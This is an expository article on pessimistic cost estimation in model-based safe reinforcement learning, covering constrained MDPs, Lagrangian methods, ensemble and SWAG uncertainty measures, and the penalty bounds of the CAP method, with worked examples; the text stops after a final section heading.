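# Pessimistic cost estimates in safe reinforcement learning with learned world models

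## Cost limits, learned models and the danger of average predictions

Pessimistic cost estimation is a technique in safe reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents must learn a task without doing too much harm. In reinforcement learning, an agent (such as a robot's control program) tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm. Some agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state, the reward and the harm from the current state and action, so they can test a policy in prediction before trying it in reality. These predictions are poor where the agent has little data, so pessimistic methods estimate how inaccurate they are and raise the predicted harm to allow for the error.

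### Reward, cost and budget

Most of this work states the problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a formalism that usually goes back, in citations, to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. At each step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns two separate numbers: a reward $r$ and a cost $c$, which is above zero when something unsafe happens. The agent has to solve

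$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $T$ is the last step of an episode, which is one complete run of the task. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all randomness in the starting state, the agent's choices and the environment's behaviour. A human designer sets the budget $d$. Many authors also multiply the terms for step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1, so that later events count for less and the sum stays finite in a task without an end.

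In this literature, "violation" can refer to a policy or a single episode. A policy violates the constraint if its expected total cost $J_c$ exceeds $d$, and an episode violates it if the total cost in that episode exceeds $d$. A policy can therefore satisfy the constraint and still produce violating episodes.

If safety is only a penalty subtracted from the reward, an agent can offset harmful behaviour by earning more reward. Suppose the penalty is one point for each unit of cost. A shortcut through a hazardous area that earns 60 extra points and adds 40 units of cost still gains 20 points overall, so the agent takes it. A cost budget of 25 rules out the same shortcut, however much reward it earns. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) explain that they keep the objective and the safety requirement separate so that the agent cannot reach a high score through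 harmful behaviour.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei add, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that a designer usually knows how much harm is tolerable but cannot work out, before training, which penalty will produce that amount. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too large may keep the agent from learning anything. A fixed penalty also does nothing to limit harm during training. They concede that someone still has to write the cost function, and that critics think constraints merely move the problem of specifying good behaviour elsewhere. They reply that costs should transfer better than rewards, since "do not strike a person" applies to a robot whatever it is building.

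The budget also means that costs below the limit don't count against the agent, so if it can gain reward by causing more harm, it will do so until it reaches the limit. Ray and his co-authors consider this appropriate because safety requirements tend to have a point beyond which reducing cost further doesn't make a system meaningfully safer. Their argument holds only if the budget has been set at that point.

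### What a limit on expected cost promises

The constraint limits an average, which is a weaker thing than most people mean by "safe". The simplest cost function is 1 on an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, so that total cost is a count of unsafe steps. For this case Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof that links the average to a probability. The chance that at least one step is unsafe cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the individual steps, and that sum is the expected count:

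$$\Pr(\text{any unsafe step}) \;\le\; \sum_t \Pr(\text{step } t \text{ is unsafe}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}] .$$

A budget of 0.01, without discounting, therefore holds the probability of any unsafe event to 1% or less. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) interprets the constraint as a bound on the probability of visiting harmful states. This bound is informative only for budgets below 1, since no probability exceeds 1. Ray and his co-authors used 0/1 costs, episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25 in their experiments on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. An agent can do something unsafe in every episode and still be well within that budget.

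A budget of 25 also doesn't determine how the harm is distributed across episodes. One policy might spend 25 steps in a hazard in every episode, and another might spend none in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth. Both have an expected cost of 25. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object to treating rare severe events and frequent mild ones equally, and propose a measure based on the number of consecutive unsafe steps.

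Experiments show this effect. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) built a double-pendulum task in which performance and safety conflict. Policies trained with two standard methods for limiting expected cost favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The average cost was within the budget, but individual episodes varied widely, and some resembled those of an agent with no safety constraint. *Sauté RL* therefore gives the policy the remaining budget as an input and applies a large penalty once the budget is used up, to try to keep every episode within it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) tracks cost within 40 episodes of one policy per task. On the navigation tasks, the worst episodes accumulated unsafe steps over a substantial part of the run rather than in a single incident.

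A designer can get a probability limit from the CMDP by making the budget small enough. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by choosing the cost function so that, without discounting, the constraint limits the expected number of unsafe steps to $\delta$. The probability of any unsafe step is then also at most $\delta$. However, the constraint also excludes some policies that meet the probability limit. For example, a policy that enters a hazard in 1% of episodes, and then stays there for 200 steps, meets a 1% probability limit but has an expected count of 2 unsafe steps.

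When the bad event can happen only once per episode, for instance because a crash ends the run, the expected number of bad events equals the probability of one, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) shows. With discounting, a discounted version of the equality holds.

### The Lagrange multiplier

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximise one number and have no slot for a constraint. The usual way round this is to fold the constraint into the objective with an adjustable price, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

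$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

If a policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive, and raising $\lambda$ lowers the objective without limit. If the policy keeps within the budget, the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$, where only the reward remains. The combined problem therefore has the same solution as the constrained one.

In practice an algorithm alternates small steps. It improves the policy at the current price, then updates the price:

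$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. With $\eta=0.01$ and a budget of 25, a policy whose cost is 45 raises $\lambda$ by 0.2, and one whose cost is 15 lowers it by 0.1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls $\lambda$ a learned price of constraint violation. It differs from the fixed penalty in that the designer chooses the budget and the algorithm looks for the price.

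However, $\lambda$ responds to the agent's behaviour with a delay. The agent keeps exceeding the budget while $\lambda$ climbs, and $\lambda$ stays high after the cost has fallen, which makes the agent over-cautious until $\lambda$ decays and the cycle restarts. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced violations during training to these oscillations. They damped the oscillations by making $\lambda$ also respond to the current excess and to how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) continues the work on better controllers. But when Sootla and colleagues tried the update from Stooke's group, training became steadier while the final policies behaved much like those from the basic method, because both methods solve the same problem, with the same constraint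 on average cost.

### Learning inside a model

The update for $\lambda$ requires a value for $J_c(\pi)$. A model-free method, which never learns to predict the environment, gets this value from real episodes, so it has to keep running into hazards to learn about them. This causes a lot of harm over a long training run, and in the Safety Gym experiments the two simpler robots trained for ten million steps each.

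A model-based agent gets most of its practice elsewhere. As and colleagues describe a loop:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores what happened.
2. It fits the world model to all the data so far.
3. It improves its policy using episodes that the model generates, then returns to the real environment with the new policy.

Predicted episodes cause no real harm, and the agent can generate as many as its computing power allows, so it needs far fewer real ones. But in the third step the agent enforces $\hat J_c(\pi)\le d$, where the hat marks the model's estimate. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this does not guarantee $J_c(\pi)\le d$ in the real environment. The multiplier $\lambda$ does not prevent violations if it also relies on the model. For example, if the budget is 15 and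 the model predicts a cost of 8 when the true cost is 20, $\lambda$ falls towards zero and the agent pursues reward as if its policy were safe.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Predictions of harm can be uncertain for two unrelated reasons. Wendl and colleagues write the environment as $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)+\omega_t$, where $f$ is a fixed but unknown rule and $\omega_t$ is random noise. The noise is aleatoric uncertainty. A wheel may slip on one run and grip on the next, and the agent can't predict which, however much data it has. Ignorance of $f$ is epistemic uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues represent it as a set of plausible models, all consistent with the data so far, which narrows as the agent collects more.

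An invented example shows why the difference matters for a cost limit. A robot can go through a narrow passage, where a collision would cost 50 and end the episode. The cost budget is 15, so the collision probability can be at most 0.3. The robot has little data about the passage, and three models fit that data equally well. Their predicted collision probabilities are 0, 0.1 and 0.4, which give expected costs of 0, 5 and 20.

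| How the robot combines the three predictions | Estimated cost | Within the budget of 15? |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 8.3 | Yes |
| Average plus one standard deviation (8.5) | 16.8 | No |
| Highest | 20 | No |

If the three models are equally likely to be correct, 8.3 is the correct expected cost of using the passage. But the passage has one true collision probability, which stays the same each time the robot drives through. If the third model is correct, the policy's average cost is 20, and it violates the constraint for as long as the robot keeps using it.

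Now suppose that all three models put the probability at one in six. The average is again 8.3, but the standard deviation across models is zero and every row of the table would give the same answer. The robot still collides in one run out of six. That risk is aleatoric, and the CMDP permits it, because the designer chose a budget with room for it. The standard deviation in the table responds only to disagreement between models, and disagreement is what more data can settle. (Real agents get their set of models from ensembles of networks or from approximate Bayesian inference.)

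Pessimism also has a drawback here. If the first model is correct, the robot has rejected a harmless route, perhaps the best one available.

### Why optimisation seeks out the model's mistakes

The agent searches for policies with high predicted reward and an acceptable predicted cost. A policy can meet these criteria because it is safe or because the model underestimates its cost, so the model's errors are less likely to cancel out than they would be for a policy picked at random. Policy optimisation can therefore exploit the inaccuracies of the estimated model, which As and colleagues describe as overfitting.

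Suppose a robot is choosing among ten routes that all truly cost 20, over its budget of 15, and its model's estimate for each route is independently 8 too high or 8 too low with equal probability. The errors average zero, but any route with a low estimate appears to cost 12 and passes as safe. The chance that none of the ten passes is 1 in 1,024, so the robot will almost certainly find a route that looks safe but exceeds the budget. Training a neural-network policy involves searching through vastly more than ten alternatives.

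The loop corrects such errors unevenly. When the model underestimates the cost of an area, the agent goes there, collides, and learns from the collision. But the agent stays away from areas where the model overestimates cost, so it collects no data that could correct the mistake.

### Safe in the end, or safe throughout

Because those corrective collisions are real, it matters when a method has to be safe. A constraint on the final policy doesn't restrict the policies the agent uses during training. According to Wachi and colleagues, methods built on cumulative costs usually aim for safety after training has converged and only encourage it before then. Methods that guarantee safety during training typically constrain every step.

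Ray and colleagues therefore report the average cost per step over all of training as well as the cost of the final policy. A budget of 25 per 1,000 steps corresponds to a rate of 0.025. At exactly that rate, a training run of ten million steps would contain 250,000 unsafe steps, which would be harmless in a simulator but unacceptable for most physical machines. They also acknowledge that a run that swings between very safe and very dangerous behavior can have the same rate as a steady one.

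Wendl and colleagues set a stricter standard by requiring $J_c(\pi_n)\le d$ for the policy $\pi_n$ of every training episode $n$. This still constrains only expected cost, so a single episode can exceed the budget $d$. The standard is hardest to meet at the start of training, when the model has almost no data, and their method depends on the agent starting with a cautious policy that already keeps within the budget.

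## How ensembles and Bayesian networks measure model uncertainty

The robot at the narrow passage had three models that all fitted its data, so it could compare their predictions. A real agent has to produce such a set of models itself. It can train several neural networks on the same task, or train a single network and then sample other sets of weights near the trained ones.

### Training a probabilistic ensemble

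*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to train several networks, and later methods commonly adopt this approach. Its algorithm, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), plans only for reward and has no cost limit. On a simulated running task, PETS needed about an eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic, a strong model-free method.

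Each network in PETS predicts a distribution instead of a single next state. From the state $s$ and action $a$ it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every component of the next state, such as a joint angle or a speed, and these define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Training lowers the negative log-likelihood, a loss that is small when the network gave high probability to what actually happened. For one component, leaving out constants, the loss is

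$$\sum_n \left[\frac{\big(\mu(s_n,a_n)-s_{n+1}\big)^2}{\sigma(s_n,a_n)^2}+\log \sigma(s_n,a_n)^2\right].$$

Increasing $\sigma$ makes the fraction smaller but the logarithm larger. If the network's errors in some situation are typically about 2 units, and it can't reduce them, the loss is lowest at $\sigma=2$. The network therefore learns how noisy each situation is, and can predict a wide spread for a wheel on ice and a narrow one for a wheel on carpet.

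The predicted variance captures aleatoric uncertainty, but it does not show where a single network lacks data. The loss is computed only on recorded transitions, so nothing constrains $\sigma$ anywhere else. Chua and colleagues warn that the predicted variance takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data. For example, it may be close to zero for a part of the building that the robot has never entered.

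PETS therefore trains several networks (five in all of Chua and colleagues' experiments). Each network's training set consists of $N$ transitions drawn at random, with replacement, from the $N$ recorded ones. When $N$ is large, such a set leaves out about 37% of the recorded transitions and contains others more than once. The networks usually also start from different random weights. Their predictions nearly agree where data are dense, because the training sets carry nearly the same information there, and spread apart where there are no data, because each network extrapolates differently.

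To predict several steps ahead, PETS makes many copies of the current state, called particles. It sends each particle through one of the networks, samples a next state from the predicted distribution, and feeds that state back in for the next step. A particle can switch to a randomly chosen network at every step (the TS1 variant) or keep the same network for the whole prediction (TS∞).

The choice between TS1 and TS∞ strongly affects how much uncertainty the agent predicts. Suppose three networks predict, without any noise, that a robot drifts sideways by −1, 0 and +1 cm per step. Under TS∞, the particles end up at −10, 0 and +10 cm after ten steps, a standard deviation of 8.2 cm. Under TS1, the drifts partly cancel and the standard deviation is only 2.6 cm. The true drift is fixed, like the collision probability in the narrow passage, so TS∞ describes the agent's ignorance better. TS∞ also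 separates the two kinds of uncertainty, because the spread among particles that share a network comes from predicted noise, while the differences between the networks' averages come from lack of data.

### Separating noise from missing data

The same separation works for a single step. With $B$ networks that count equally, the law of total variance splits the variance of the combined prediction into two parts:

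$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(s')}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sigma_i^2}_{\text{average predicted noise}}+\underbrace{\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}} .$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the networks' means. Two hypothetical ensembles of three networks show what each part measures.

| | Networks predict different means | Networks predict the same mean |
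|---|---|---|
| Predicted means | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Predicted standard deviation of each network | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average predicted noise (variance) | 0.25 | 1 |
| Disagreement (variance) | 0.67 | 0 |
| Disagreement (standard deviation) | 0.82 | 0 |
| Total variance | 0.92 | 1 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.5 | 1 |

The left column shows a lack of data and the right column shows only noise, so a penalty for model uncertainty should be larger on the left. A penalty equal to the largest predicted standard deviation is instead larger on the right, at 1 compared with 0.5 on the left. A penalty on the total variance is also larger on the right, but only slightly.

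Even zero disagreement doesn't show that an ensemble is accurate, because its networks can all make the same wrong prediction. They usually share an architecture and most of their data, so they may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### The two measures in CAP

Conservative and Adaptive Penalty (CAP), a method by Ma and colleagues, adds $\kappa\,u(s,a)$ to the predicted cost of each step, where $u$ is an uncertainty measure and $\kappa$ is the penalty weight. The choice of $u$ depends on the type of input.

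For low-dimensional states, such as the 17 numbers that describe HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, CAP trains an ensemble of five networks in the style of PETS and sets

$$u(s,a)=\max_{i}\ \lVert\Sigma_i(s,a)\rVert_F .$$

$\Sigma_i$ holds the standard deviations that network $i$ predicts, and the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, standard deviations of 3 and 4 give a norm of 5. The formula doesn't use the predicted means, so this is the measure that ranks the two columns of the table in the wrong order. On a slippery floor where the wheels skid at random, the penalty stays high no matter how often the robot has crossed it.

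This does not fit well with the purpose of the penalty, which is to cover the gap between the learned model and the real environment (the next section gives the bound). In the version of CAP for small grid worlds, Ma and colleagues use $\kappa/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$. That penalty halves whenever the number of visits quadruples, but the largest predicted standard deviation is not guaranteed to shrink in this way.

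The measure still has some merit. HalfCheetah's simulated physics contain no random noise, so a predicted standard deviation above zero there reflects model error. Taking the largest of five values also gives some protection away from the training data, where a single network might output an arbitrarily small one. Ma and colleagues took the measure from earlier work on learning from fixed data sets. They tested several values of $\kappa$ but did not compare the measure with disagreement between the networks, so their results don't show how much the choice matters. It would probably matter most on a physical machine with real noise.

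Images need a different approach. CAP's image version uses PlaNet, a world model that compresses each image into a latent state and predicts how that state changes. PlaNet has only one transition network, so there is nothing to compare it with, and training five complete world models would be expensive. CAP instead trains five small extra networks beside it. Each one receives the deterministic part of the latent state, $h$, together with the action, and predicts the random part of the next latent state. The uncertainty is the variance of their predictions:

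$$u(h,a)=\operatorname{Var}_i\big[\mu_i(h,a)\big].$$

This measure, latent disagreement, comes from research on curiosity. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019), the agent's reward is the variance across an ensemble's predictions, so it seeks out places where the models differ and collects data that would resolve the disagreement. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) moved the calculation into the latent space of a world model. It explains that the predictors start from different weights and see the data in a different order, so their outputs differ on unseen inputs and become more alike once those inputs join the training set. The predictors are small and look only one step ahead, which keeps the extra computation low. CAP uses the same measure for the opposite purpose, penalizing the agent for going where the predictors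 differ.

Latent disagreement can fall even when the outcome of an action is random, because all five predictors learn the same average outcome, as in the right column of the table. CAP's penalty should therefore fade with experience when the agent learns from images, but it can persist on low-dimensional states. The raw variance is very small, so Ma and colleagues multiply it to bring it to the scale of the other measure. The factor is 10,000 according to their description and 100,000 according to their list of settings. A value of $\kappa$ is therefore meaningful only together with the uncertainty measure it multiplies.

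The small predictors also miss some of the world model's errors, because they learn to predict latent states that the world model itself produces. If the model compresses an image of a hazard and an image of clear floor into nearly the same latent state, all five predictors will make similar predictions of the next state, and the penalty will be low.

### SWAG: a Gaussian over the network's weights

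An ensemble is a practical substitute for a Bayesian calculation that is infeasible to do exactly for large networks. The calculation starts with a probability distribution over all possible network weights $\theta$ and updates it on the data $\mathcal D$ to get the posterior $p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)$, which gives more probability to weights that explain the data well. Each draw from the posterior is one plausible world model.

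Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, proposed an approximation called SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian). Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights on small random batches of data. The weights never quite settle, and SWAG uses the path they take:

1. Train the network until it predicts well, or start from one that already does.
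2. Continue training with a high, constant learning rate, so that the weights keep moving among solutions that fit the data about equally well. Record the weights at intervals.
3. Average the recorded weights. This average, $\bar\theta$, is the centre of the Gaussian.
4. Measure how far the recorded weights spread around the centre.
5. Draw new sets of weights from the Gaussian. Each draw is a posterior sample and works as a complete network.

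For the spread in step 4, SWAG keeps a running average of the squared weights, $\overline{\theta^2}$, next to the running average of the weights themselves. As the formula in *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) shows, the variance of every single weight then follows from a subtraction:

$$\Sigma_{\text{diag}}=\operatorname{diag}\big(\overline{\theta^2}-\bar\theta^{\,2}\big).$$

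If one weight takes the values 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, its average is 1.0 and the average of its squares is 1.027, so its variance is 0.027. New draws of that weight will mostly fall within a few tenths of 1.0.

These variances treat the weights as independent, but two weights may have to change together to keep the predictions accurate. SWAG therefore also stores the differences between the last $K$ recorded sets of weights and the average, as *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025) describes for a model of forces between atoms. Those differences form a low-rank covariance matrix, which records joint changes in at most $K$ directions instead of for every pair of weights. The full Gaussian combines this matrix with the variances.

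As and colleagues used SWAG in LAMBDA, their agent that learns from images. LAMBDA's world model is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), like PlaNet's, and has many weights. They say they chose SWAG because it needs less computation and memory than an ensemble of separately trained models. LAMBDA draws several posterior samples, predicts with each, and compares the resulting rewards and costs.

SWAG saves computation because it takes its Gaussian from a single training run. *Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2023) gives the same reason for using it on language models. Whether SWAG also saves memory depends on the settings. The two running averages take as much space as two extra copies of the network, and each of the $K$ stored differences takes as much as one more, so a large $K$ could need more memory than storing five networks.

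SWAG covers more of the model than CAP's small predictors do. Each sample is a full alternative world model that can generate a whole episode on its own, like a particle that keeps its network under TS∞. But all the samples have weights close to those from one training run, so they may miss an explanation of the data that a network with different starting weights would have found. The width of the Gaussian also depends on the learning rate, since a higher rate moves the weights further at each step. Maddox and colleagues report that in their experiments SWAG matches the shape of the true posterior and detects unfamiliar inputs well. Those tests used fixed data sets, with no policy searching for the model's mistakes.

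### Long predictions in latent space

Agents that learn from images apply these measures to predictions that span many steps. The penalty at step 10 depends on the latent state that the model predicted for step 9, and that state may already be wrong. Two studies from 2026 tested whether the measured uncertainty rises as such predictions become less accurate.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the world model of Dreamer, a successor to PlaNet that also uses an RSSM. They trained it on four simulated control tasks, with five training runs per task, and added five one-step latent predictors much like CAP's. For each run, they picked the ten starting states where these predictors disagreed least and the ten where they disagreed most. From each state, the model predicted 50 steps ahead ten times, without any new images. They then carried out the same actions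 in the simulator and measured how far the predicted body positions were from those in the simulator.

The position error grew in both groups, but disagreement did not. Disagreement stayed low when predictions started from familiar states, and when they started from unfamiliar ones it began high but quickly dropped to the familiar level, while the predictions kept getting worse. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the model's predicted states drift back towards regions well covered by the training data, whatever the real system would do. The five predictors agree in those regions, so the penalty disappears. The model also overestimated reward on these long predictions. By contrast, an ensemble working directly on body positions and speeds became unstable from an unfamiliar start, and its uncertainty stayed high.

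Part of the drop in disagreement from unfamiliar states may come from how the researchers chose those states, since states picked for extreme disagreement tend to be followed by less extreme ones whatever the model does. The familiar group doesn't have this problem, and its error also grew while disagreement stayed flat. The evidence for the attractor is weaker because it rests on plots of the predicted paths, which Berger and colleagues call observations rather than definitive findings. They also didn't measure costs, and CAP predicts only 12 steps ahead on images, so less error can build up than over 50 steps. Still, a pessimistic agent relies on the penalty being high where the model is wrong, and the penalty may not be high there over long predictions in this kind of model.

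In the second study, *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared seventeen existing uncertainty measures on four world models. In one test, they trained an agent in a maze with one room sealed off, then opened the room and checked whether its images produced higher uncertainty than familiar ones. The score is the probability that a random image from the new room gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. In another test, they replaced the actions in a predicted episode with random ones and divided the resulting uncertainty by its value under the original actions. A ratio of 1 means the uncertainty did not change. The table gives their results for latent disagreement among five predictors, averaged over five training runs.

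| World model | New room (0.5 = chance) | Random actions, lowest and highest ratio on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.33 | 0.91 to 1.04 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.33 | 0.96 to 1.33 |
| EMERALD | 0.83 | 1.01 to 1.72 |
| OC-STORM | 0.59 | 0.86 to 4.18 |

Latent disagreement did worst in the maze on DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, which are recurrent models like those in CAP and LAMBDA. On both, disagreement was usually lower in the new room than in the old corridors, so a penalty based on it would also have been lower in the one place the agent had never seen. Wen and colleagues point out that the new room's walls look familiar, which leads the model to predict confidently. Training three complete copies of DreamerV3 did not help, and their disagreement scored 0.21. Latent disagreement worked better on EMERALD and OC-STORM, which use transformers.

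The measure that came first in every comparison was Wen and colleagues' own, and other groups have not yet repeated the tests. The ratios are also hard to compare between measures, because a measure that is already high on familiar input can rise a lot and still have a ratio near 1.

The seventeen measures did not include SWAG. The most similar one was a Laplace approximation, which also draws weights from a Gaussian around one trained solution. Its uncertainty estimate fell under random actions in 10 of the 16 combinations of world model and task, and on EMERALD's walking task it dropped to 6% of its normal value. Whether SWAG would do better is an open question that matters for LAMBDA, because LAMBDA's caution depends on SWAG's uncertainty estimates.

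## Adding model uncertainty to the predicted cost

Even if an agent could measure its model's one-step errors perfectly, it would not know how much to add to its predicted cost, because the effect of an error depends on where it happens. A robot that misjudges one step beside a staircase may incur costs for the rest of the episode, while the same error in an empty room adds none. In the theory behind CAP, Ma and colleagues derive an addition that is always large enough to keep the estimate from falling below the true cost.

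### From one-step errors to total cost

Let $p$ be the true distribution of the next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\hat p$ be the model's prediction of it. $V(s)$ is the expected discounted future cost of following the policy from state $s$ in the real environment.

Now imagine an episode in which the model generates the first $k$ transitions and the real environment generates the rest. Call its expected total cost $C_k$. Then $C_0$ is the true cost $J_c(\pi)$, and as $k$ grows, $C_k$ approaches the model's estimate $\hat J_c(\pi)$. $C_k$ and $C_{k+1}$ differ only in the transition at step $k$, which comes from the real environment in one and from the model in the other:

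$$C_k-C_{k+1}=\gamma^{k+1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat p,\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat p}V(s')\Big].$$

Summing these differences over all $k$ cancels the intermediate terms and leaves $J_c(\pi)-\hat J_c(\pi)$ on the left. The total error is therefore a sum of one-step errors, each weighted by how much it changes the future cost.

The agent can't compute the bracket, because it knows neither $p$ nor $V$. Ma and colleagues replace $V$ with a worst case. They choose a set $\mathcal F$ of functions on states and assume that $V$, divided by some number $\beta$, belongs to it. The integral probability metric is the largest gap between the two predictions that any function in the set can produce:

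$$D_{\mathcal F}(s,a)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat p}f(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}f(s')\Big| .$$

The bracket is then at most $\beta D_{\mathcal F}$, which gives CAP's lemma:

$$J_c(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat p,\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\beta\,D_{\mathcal F}(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The true cost is at most the model's cost plus $\gamma\beta$ times the model error along the path that the model imagines. The agent can generate that path without acting in the real environment. (One line of the proof in Ma and colleagues' appendix lacks a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, but the lemma in their main text is correct.)

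The agent still needs a number $u(s,a)$ that is at least $D_{\mathcal F}(s,a)$ for every state and action. It can then add $\gamma\beta u$ to the cost of each step and look for a policy whose inflated total is within the budget $d$. The policy's true cost is at most the inflated total, so it is also within $d$. This holds for every policy, so the search can't turn up an exception, however many policies it tries. The converse fails, because a policy whose true cost is within $d$ can have an inflated total above $d$.

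### The choice of metric

For small environments, Ma and colleagues let $\mathcal F$ contain every function with values between −1 and 1. If each step costs between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the future cost $V$ lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)=100$, so $\beta=100$ is large enough.

Suppose a robot in a doorway either stays on the floor, where its future cost is 0, or falls down a step, where its future cost is 50. The model's predicted probability of falling is 0.1, and the true probability is 0.3. The bracket is then $0.2\times 50=10$. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is 0.2, so with $\beta=100$ the bound is $100\times 0.2=20$. This is twice the real error because the bound allows for a future cost of 100 after a fall.

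Ma and colleagues treat their metric as equal to the total variation distance. It is actually twice that distance, because the worst-case function is 1 wherever the model's probability is too high and −1 wherever it is too low. Their penalty is still large enough when costs lie between 0 and 1, because subtracting 50 from $V$ leaves the bracket unchanged and gives a function between −50 and 50. The bracket is therefore at most 50 times the metric, or 100 times the total variation distance. If costs could range from −1 to 1, the penalty would have to be twice as large.

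### A guarantee for environments with few states

When there are few enough states to count visits, the agent can estimate $\hat p$ from how often each outcome followed each action. Let $n(s,a)$ be the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, with $|\mathcal S|$ states and $|\mathcal A|$ actions in all. Ma and colleagues set

$$u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{4|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\delta}} .$$

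Their theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, any policy that meets the inflated budget also meets the true one. Here $\delta$ bounds the probability that unrepresentative data make $u$ smaller than the model's error somewhere.

A corollary extends the theorem to all $K$ policies that the agent computes during training. It allows each one a failure probability of $\delta/K$, so by the union bound, the chance that at least one fails is at most their sum, $\delta$. This only adds a factor of $K$ inside the logarithm, so covering a whole training run changes the formula's value little. The proof treats the visit counts as fixed, although they depend on earlier training. Allowing for every possible count would enlarge the logarithm further.

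The corollary covers only policies that solve the inflated problem. CAP collects its first data with a random policy, which the corollary leaves out.

### How large the penalty has to be

Ma and colleagues tested CAP on grid worlds with 64 cells and 4 actions, in which 20% of moves slip in a random direction. With $\delta=0.05$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\beta=100$, the theorem requires the following penalties.

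| Visits to each state-action pair | $u$ | Penalty per step, $\gamma\beta u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.00 | 99 |
| 500 | 0.40 | 39 |
| 50,000 | 0.040 | 3.9 |
| 78 million | 0.0010 | 0.1 |

The true cost of a step is at most 1, and the true total for any policy is at most 100. After 500 visits to every pair, the penalty alone gives every policy a predicted total of about 3,900, so no policy can meet a sensible budget. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 would take about 20 billion transitions across the 256 pairs. Covering 30 training policies instead of one would raise $u$ after 500 visits from 0.40 to 0.46.

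The experiments collected 500 transitions in each of 30 rounds, or about 59 per pair if the agent spread them evenly. At 59 visits $u$ is 1.16, but the total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so the theorem would give the agent no information about its model's accuracy. CAP finished all 100 random grid worlds without computing a policy that violated the constraint. Ma and colleagues present this as support for their theory, but they used a much smaller penalty that adjusts during training, so the result is evidence for the adjustable penalty.

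Most of the excess comes from $\beta$. A value of 100 assumes that a mispredicted step could move the agent from a place with no future cost to one where it incurs a cost of 1 on every later step. In an open grid, an agent that lands in a bad cell can usually leave it. If the future costs of any two cells differed by at most 2, $\beta=2$ would be enough, and the penalty after 500 visits would be about 0.8. But choosing this value requires knowing that limit in advance.

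### The penalty that CAP uses

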